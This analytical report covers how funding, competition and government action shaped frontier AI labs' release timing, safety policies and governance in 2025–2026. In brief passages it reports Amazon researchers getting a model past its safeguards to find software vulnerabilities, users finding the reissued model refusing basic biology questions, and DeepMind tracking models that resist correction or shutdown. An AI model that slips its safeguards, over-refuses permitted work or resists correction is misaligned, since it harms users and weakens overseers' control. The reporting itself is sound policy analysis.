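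Labs also keep some strong models for their own research. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. OpenAI said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for months. Google gave its model to a small group of mathematicians, and in August it sold subscribers a faster version that performed at bronze level. The full version took hours on difficult problems, which made it too slow and expensive for most users. In this case OpenAI, which relied on investors, and Google, which relied on advertising, behaved similarly.

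A lab can benefit from using a model in its own research without releasing it. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's software. Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of 2026. A private model that made this research 10% more productive would have been worth about $600 million, far less than a popular product earns.

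A lab can usually sell a model and use it for research at the same time. A model's value for research therefore explains a delay in its release only if the lab has too few chips to do both, or if rivals would learn from the public version. The second reason becomes stronger as models do more of the work of building their successors. A lab that needs revenue soon will want to sell its best model, while one with plenty of cash can afford to keep it private and pull further ahead. Outsiders would have trouble telling which choice a lab had made.

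### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from selling its best models, for reasons unrelated to the company's finances. The episode is therefore a rough natural experiment on what a lab loses when it can't sell its best model.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised this with the White House. On June 12, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

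Anthropic disagreed with the order, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same simple flaws and that applying the order's standard everywhere would stop nearly all new releases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

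The effect on revenue was too small to see in the published figures. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, even though both models were unavailable for the last 18 days of the quarter. Growth then fell to 47%, but neither Nolan nor Mowshowitz gave the withdrawal as a reason. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable would have added 10% to that, losing it for 18 days cost Anthropic about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue.

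Customers were inconvenienced, but Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, and few businesses could have come to depend on Fable in three days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable came back, some users found that it refused basic biology questions or restricted their programming work, and others objected to limits on how much Fable use their subscriptions covered. Anthropic responded by extending subscribers' full access until July 12.

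Anthropic still went public in November despite the withdrawal, at a much higher valuation than in May. The company listed the episode as a business risk, and Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports its warning that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm". A stronger warning in the same document, about "material revenue losses", referred to the February dispute with the military.

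Anthropic could evidently survive a few weeks without its best model, which weakens the argument that its computing bills force it to release on time. But it might lose more sales from a delay it chose. Customers knew that the government had caused this delay and that it might end any day, and the government had also restricted Anthropic's main rival. A company that held back a model for six months while competitors sold better ones would probably lose far more than 2% of a quarter's sales.

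Amazon's role also suggests that investors don't always want faster releases. Amazon was a major shareholder in Anthropic and sold Fable through its cloud, yet its report led to the withdrawal. It may have acted out of concern about security, but it also competes with Anthropic and has invested in OpenAI, so its interests were mixed.

### Government access before release

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at about the same time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, then released the three models in the GPT-5.6 family more widely in July. Its growth picked up after the launch, and no evidence links its trouble raising money that autumn to the few weeks of restricted access.

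President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 calling for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing, but after the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. A lab that declines to take part now knows that the government may act anyway. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement with Anthropic a "fragile truce".

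Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and promised staff and computing capacity for the tests. Such a review would delay each release but would not necessarily make releases less frequent. A lab that finishes a model every 45 days and waits 30 days before releasing it still releases one every 45 days. Since June 2026, a release date reflects the government's timetable as well as the lab's own plans, so outsiders can infer even less from a launch that falls near a funding round.

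### Investors' rights to the models

Some investors have a contractual say in where a model is sold. At OpenAI, financing first narrowed access and then widened it. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI also had to sell software developers access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud until an expert panel confirmed that it had built AGI, so a company that ran everything on Amazon's cloud couldn't buy OpenAI's latest model there. In April 2026, after Amazon had also become a large investor, OpenAI and Microsoft made Microsoft's rights non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell through other clouds.

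Anthropic sells Claude through its own website and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all three of which have invested in it. The clouds reach businesses that already have accounts with them. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic records sales through the clouds at the full price customers pay. But cloud customers don't always get a model at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers. Fable, for example, returned to Anthropic's website on July 1 and to the three clouds later.

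The same three companies are helping Anthropic write a common standard for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. Under the draft, severity depends on how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique allows, how easily someone can use it and how hard it is to discover. A shared standard could prevent another dispute like the one in June. It would also give the three companies some influence over how quickly Anthropic must respond when someone finds a flaw.

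Funding has its clearest effect on whether a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can run a model whose weights are public without paying its maker. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business model. A lab that relies on those sales to pay its computing bills can't easily give away its best model. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, but both were weaker than GPT-5, which it began selling two days later. Anthropic has kept the weights of its Claude models private.

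Safety gives labs another reason to keep their weights private. A company can't recall a published model or add a classifier to copies that other people run, so an order like the one of June 12 would have had little effect on an open version of Fable. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was among the models that could find the same flaws. Even Meta, which doesn't need to sell its models, grew more cautious. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it published.

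## Whether safety policies were loosened as the sums grew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, twelve days after announcing a $30 billion funding round. OpenAI loosened its own policy in April 2025, fifteen days after announcing a round of up to $40 billion. The timing looks bad for both companies, but Anthropic made one of its most important changes much earlier, when far less money was involved, and Google DeepMind, which didn't need investors, made a similar change.

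### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

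Each level required its own security measures and tests. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those requirements. It planned to test a model each time its effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level, so a model that just avoided a warning would be at only two-thirds of that level at the next test.

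Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Customers would keep their existing models during a pause, so the company would give up growth but keep its current sales. The fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", though it allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being close to causing a global catastrophe.

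In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic described these rules as protocols it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause perhaps their most notable feature.

Anthropic changed its position on rivals first, in the October 2024 version of its policy. It added a footnote saying that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Anthropic still promised to pause training when necessary and to withdraw a model that it couldn't make safe. But it removed the promise about finances from its list of governance commitments, and undertook instead to "set expectations with internal stakeholders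 about the potential for such pauses".

Anthropic kept those promises in May 2025 but narrowed its security standard for level 3 models so that it no longer had to protect them from theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that hold them. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. It made the change in the same month that it first applied the level 3 rules to a Claude model.

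### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 24, 2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the stricter industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

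The table compares the main versions. The revenue figures are annualised and come from the nearest available date.

| Version | If safeguards fall behind | If rivals are less careful | Anthropic's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse for weaker safeguards, except in an extreme emergency | $87m (January 2024) |
| October 2024 | Pause training, and restrict or withdraw the model | May lower its own requirements, but must admit the overall risk | $1bn (end of 2024) |
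| February 2026 | Explain the risk publicly; delay only in certain competitive situations | Follows its own plan, without promising to meet the industry-wide standard | $9bn (end of 2025) |
| July 2026 | As in February, but "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too | As in February | $47bn (May 2026) |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) promises to delay in two cases. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will also delay to match their safety measures.

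Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when a lab has most reason to cut corners. If Amodei is right that American labs are seldom more than a few months apart, clear leads are rare. The other condition is also hard to meet. If Anthropic had four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of showing that its models were safe, there would be only a 41% chance that all four succeeded.

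Anthropic did add some checks. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to go ahead. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to risks that other companies create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees its safety work, must both approve the risk report. In 2023 Anthropic had ruled out that justification altogether.

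### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement of the new version. One was that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

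Its second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they mostly hadn't. The third was that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a study in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause but defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would never have to. It said, fairly, that this would undermine the intent of the policy, and an openly weaker promise is better than a strong one that means nothing. But a promise to pause is most useful when a safety standard is hard to meet. Anthropic says it had met the level 3 standard at a reasonable cost, so it gave up the promise before keeping it became expensive.

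Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset, but wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That warning is clear in the October 2024 policy, but in 2023 Anthropic had allowed itself to do this only in emergencies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

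### OpenAI's framework and the release of Astra

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on April 15, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now release "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate precautions. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

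Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before its release. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

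Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. OpenAI could in principle go down to 61% if it believed that people with bad intentions would use the rival's model instead. The clause stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but lets it lower its safeguards almost to that lab's level. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any such adjustment.

One outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and now addresses it through its usage rules. It justified relying more on automated tests by saying it could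 now deploy better models "more often than ever". This is the closest the document comes to giving a commercial reason, although OpenAI attributed the faster pace to technical progress.

When OpenAI added a separate document in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out hacking ability at the framework's Critical level in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for dangerous actions during training and testing. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It released the model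 two days later, initially limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" depends on how one reads it. The company paused some of its work, though many people would take the phrase to mean all of it. But the promise requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, so a lab that writes them quickly would hardly have to stop. The whole episode lasted 27 days. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it was still rewriting the rules on August 18, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

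But the precautions were expensive. Constantin put the extra compute for the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI was short of money and chips at the time and was about to seek $30 billion from investors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face attack as the reasons for the new safeguards. A lab that always put revenue first would probably have chosen cheaper precautions.

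### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind, which gets most of its funding from its parent company, wrote in the February 2025 version of its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all allowed for weaker safeguards in response to rivals.

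The three companies read each other's policies. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that its new safeguards reports resembled Anthropic's. Anthropic's competitors may have copied both its rules and the exceptions to them.

Google DeepMind added rules as well as loosening them. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list. It also covered models that might resist human attempts to correct them or shut them down. This could mean a lab with its own money finds it easier to add rules, but one example is weak evidence.

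### Four explanations for the changes

Competition, pressure from investors, government policy and the difficulty of measuring danger could each have led the labs to change their policies. These explanations predict somewhat different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Does the prediction hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | Labs that need capital loosen more than Google does, especially when money is short | Partly |
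| Competition | All the labs make exceptions for rivals, however they are funded | Yes |
| Government | Labs publish more where the law requires it, and promise less where governments won't enforce rules on everyone | Mostly |
| Measurement | Labs rewrite the thresholds that gave unclear results, but still pause when in doubt | Only the first half |

Several dates count against the investor explanation. Anthropic gave itself room to follow its rivals in 2024, when its revenue was far smaller than it is now. When it dropped the promise to pause, it had just raised $30 billion and could afford a pause better than ever before. OpenAI added costly safeguards in August 2026 as its finances were getting worse. However, Anthropic filed for its stock market listing about three months after it dropped the promise, and new shareholders might not have liked a binding promise to stop work on the next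 model. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the company.

Competition explains the clauses about rivals very well. The labs wrote the explanations for these clauses themselves, so some caution is sensible. But Google DeepMind adopted a similar clause even though it had much less need to please outside investors.

Government policy had mixed effects. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's newer policy relies heavily on publishing. California can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Direct pressure from the federal government seems less important, because in the month that Anthropic rewrote its policy, it was refusing, at great risk to its business, to relax its limits on military use.

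Measurement was a problem from the start. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log of changes that, in the policy's first year, it finished one set of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of others. It then allowed six months between tests instead of three, to avoid rushed work. By February 2026, the company found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that Claude could do the work of a junior AI researcher.

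The threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research was especially hard to define. In February 2026 Anthropic set it at the ability to compress two years of progress into one. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defined it as twice the progress expected without much help from AI. In July the company added that progress must also be twice the best sustained rate it had seen before AI helped much.

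For example, suppose progress without AI's help once reached 10 points a year on some scale and would by now have slowed to 5. If AI keeps it at 10, that doubles the expected rate and meets the April definition, but the July definition requires 20 points a year. Anthropic argued that steady progress isn't the runaway acceleration it worried about. That is reasonable, but the new definition makes the promises to delay harder to trigger.

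Competition and the lack of regulation explain better than uncertainty alone why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because they make caution a greater disadvantage for a lab that acts on its own. A lab that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can still assume that it is, as Anthropic did with its level 3 safeguards in 2025.

### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

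Anthropic had not officially responded by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thought current models posed little risk. Some people suspected a publicity stunt before the listing. State of AI considered that unlikely because no bank selling a company's shares would want such a headline.

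David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's departure and criticism are worrying because outsiders rely on those reports to judge whether OpenAI follows its framework.

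OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives Korbak's account, in which the company objected to how Korbak communicated with the evaluator METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. If that account is right, OpenAI's framework, in which the company says it will work with outside testers, was weaker in practice than on paper. If the three mishandled sensitive information, as OpenAI maintains, the case has little to do with its safety policy.

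These people are not a random sample of lab employees, because the most worried are the most likely to leave or speak out. Their complaints are still useful evidence about how the companies work. They criticize the race between labs, OpenAI's culture and its treatment of outside experts, but say little about investors.

### Outside evaluators and fuller risk reports

Both companies have also given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations publish independently,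 although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic went further than its policy required. In the July version it promised an outside review only if the Trust asked for one, or if a report covered a highly capable model and left out information that a safety researcher would consider important. It also gave METR access eleven days before it published its prospectus, when an embarrassing finding could have cost it a great deal. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have waited, unless it thought the scrutiny would reassure investors.

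Anthropic's risk reports now cover some models it uses only internally, and the company must explain in them why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also say when it misses a goal in its safety roadmap. Under the 2023 policy, it mainly had to publish test results, and only where possible. However, since July, Anthropic no longer has to share the complete reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but only with at least 200 employees.

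Outside evaluators and better reports make it easier to notice when a lab takes a risk, but they don't oblige it to stop. Anthropic's 2023 promise was meant to oblige the company to stop. Anthropic has since held back Mythos Preview from most customers and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so it can still be cautious without the promise. But it now decides case by case when to be cautious, and those decisions are easier to reverse than a promise when money is tight.

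## What investors and boards can make a lab do

Investors can influence a lab by voting for its directors, by attaching conditions to their money, or by refusing to invest again. Votes matter least, because outside shareholders can't replace the board at any of the five companies that run the leading American labs. Investors' conditions and a shortage of willing investors have both changed what OpenAI does.

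### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Delaware law protects their decisions if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and didn't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Directors could probably defend in court either delaying a model for safety or releasing it for profit, so who picks the directors matters a great deal.

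Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote, all together | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
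| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly suppliers such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google own large stakes in the company but have little formal say. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they hold roughly 10% of the company, but their special share gives them a majority of the general vote.

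The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the extra votes as a way to insulate Anthropic's leaders from shareholder pressure. But the founders' wealth still depends on the share price. At the $83 offer price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion in shares.

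The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

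Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thought could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

### If shareholders demanded a release

If the board wants to hold back a finished model for six months and every outside shareholder wants it released now, the shareholders generally can't order a launch, because under Delaware law the directors manage the company. The shareholders could pass a resolution urging a launch only if the founders agreed. If all the Class A shares were voted for the resolution and the founders voted their special share against it, it would fail by 50.1% to 49.9%.

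Shareholders could instead try to elect different directors. The general vote fills three of the seven seats, and the founders decide that vote. Even if the founders sided with the shareholders and replaced all three directors, the four chosen by the trust would still be a majority.

The founders might also disagree among themselves. Any four of the seven can direct the special share, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no four agree, its votes split in proportion to the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes then went to candidates who wanted a faster release, those candidates would get 60% of the whole vote and win all three seats, but they would still be outnumbered four to three.

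The board's protection therefore depends on the trust filling all its seats. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not named a replacement in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three trust directors on a board of six. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie, so Amodei and two other directors could have approved a release against the votes of all three trust directors, though there is no sign that they did.

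It is also unclear whether decisions to release models must go to the board. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement for this in the prospectus. The trust can't simply step in, because Anthropic gives it no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The company's scaling policy requires the trust's approval only in particular cases. Otherwise the trust's main power is to choose directors who can dismiss the chief executive, which takes time, and a company can release a model in a day.

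On paper, the shareholders would lose. They could sell their shares and push down the price, but Anthropic would keep the money it had already raised.

### How the trust can be overruled

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares seem to exist partly for votes of this kind, since they give their holders no money and no vote in ordinary elections.

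Before September 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the trust's powers could be changed only if holders of 85% of the voting stock and three-quarters of the board agreed. The stock threshold had been 75% until late 2024. loops found no way around the trust in the September charter without the trust's consent, but assumed that the separate agreement governing the trust, which Anthropic had not published, contained one. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported in late October that the trust could also block major company decisions, again under undisclosed terms.

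Giving this power to employees keeps it away from Amazon, Google and short-term traders. But many employees own Anthropic shares, and a long delay could cost them a lot of money. Some have publicly asked for slower AI development, so they wouldn't necessarily vote in their own financial interest.

The founders' control could last a long time. The special share disappears only after their voting company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days, and each founder can name a confidential, ranked list of successors (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Once the share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover. The trust's share has no expiry date.

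### What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's board had far more legal power over the company than its investors did. A nonprofit controlled the business, investors' returns were capped, and Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat. On November 17, with almost no warning to Microsoft, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

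Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board.

Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI's directors without having votes, because it could offer the staff jobs. Without the staff, the directors would have controlled a company that could do very little. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if the directors it elects dismissed Amodei, because it can't keep researchers from joining Google.

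An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had caused the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker recounts. People can therefore learn less about safety from the episode than they often assume. A board with clear evidence that a model was dangerous might have kept more of the staff on its side by explaining that evidence to them.

### Conditions attached to OpenAI's money

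Investors changed OpenAI mainly by attaching conditions to their money. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if it didn't become a conventional for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The $20 billion at stake was more than OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025.

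In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would have received shares in the business but lost control of it. In April 2025, an open letter titled "Not for Private Gain" asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates. They argued that OpenAI had created nonprofit control precisely to resist investors' demands, so investors' dislike of it was a poor reason to remove it. OpenAI could reply that a nonprofit that controlled a lab without money would have little influence over AI.

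In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. Under the final settlement in October, the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove every director.

In exchange, investors got rid of the cap on their returns. Whether this leaves the foundation better off depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. As a simplified example, suppose the old caps limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion. If the company is worth V, the foundation would have received V − $1 trillion under the caps, and it now receives 0.26V. The foundation is therefore better off without the caps if V is below about $1.35 trillion, and worse off if V is above that. At $1.2 trillion, it gets $312 billion instead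 of $200 billion. At $10 trillion, it gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The settlement also gave the foundation a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would reduce that loss.

California and Delaware also set safety conditions for OpenAI. On safety and security matters, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee therefore has a clearer written power to stop a release than Anthropic's trust does.

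The committee may find its power hard to use. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the business's board.

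SoftBank paid the rest of its money in December 2025. Investors evidently cared more about uncapped returns than who appointed the directors. Their conditions changed the company, but two state officials prevented the change that safety advocates feared most.

### Conditions attached to Anthropic's money

Anthropic's suppliers have also attached conditions to some of their financing. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. AMD paid $2.5 billion early, in the November share sale, so the first half no longer depends on chip delivery and installation. Google similarly bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the conditional financing Anthropic could still request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion.

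Zinner cautions that the existence of such contract rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The known conditions concern chips and rent, and none is known to set a deadline for a model. They push Anthropic to keep expanding, which raises its bills and makes a long pause more expensive later. Anthropic has slightly reduced that pressure by taking $12.5 billion from Google and AMD in advance.

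### SpaceX and other companies run by their founders

SpaceX is just as well protected from its investors, but has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Before the listing, Elon Musk held about 42% of its shares and 79% of its votes, according to filings with the US communications regulator. Its AI company, xAI, began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped that status in 2024, before SpaceX bought it.

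| Company | Who can replace most of the directors | Legal duty to a public purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The trust | Yes |
| OpenAI | The foundation | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | No |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | No |

A leader protected from shareholders is free to slow down out of caution or speed up recklessly. Musk could delay a model for a year or release it untested, and shareholders could do little about either. At Anthropic and OpenAI, shareholders could at least object, as the public can, by pointing to the company's legal purpose, but Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation have more power to act on such objections.

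Investors don't seem to mind having little say. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control raises returns, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control.

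### OpenAI's stalled round

A lab that still needs money has to persuade investors to invest again, whatever its charter says. OpenAI found this difficult in autumn 2026. After its $30 billion round drew too little interest, it lowered the target to no more than $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and had secured about $11 billion by early November. On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the smaller round was still open and that OpenAI had delayed its listing to the first half of 2027.

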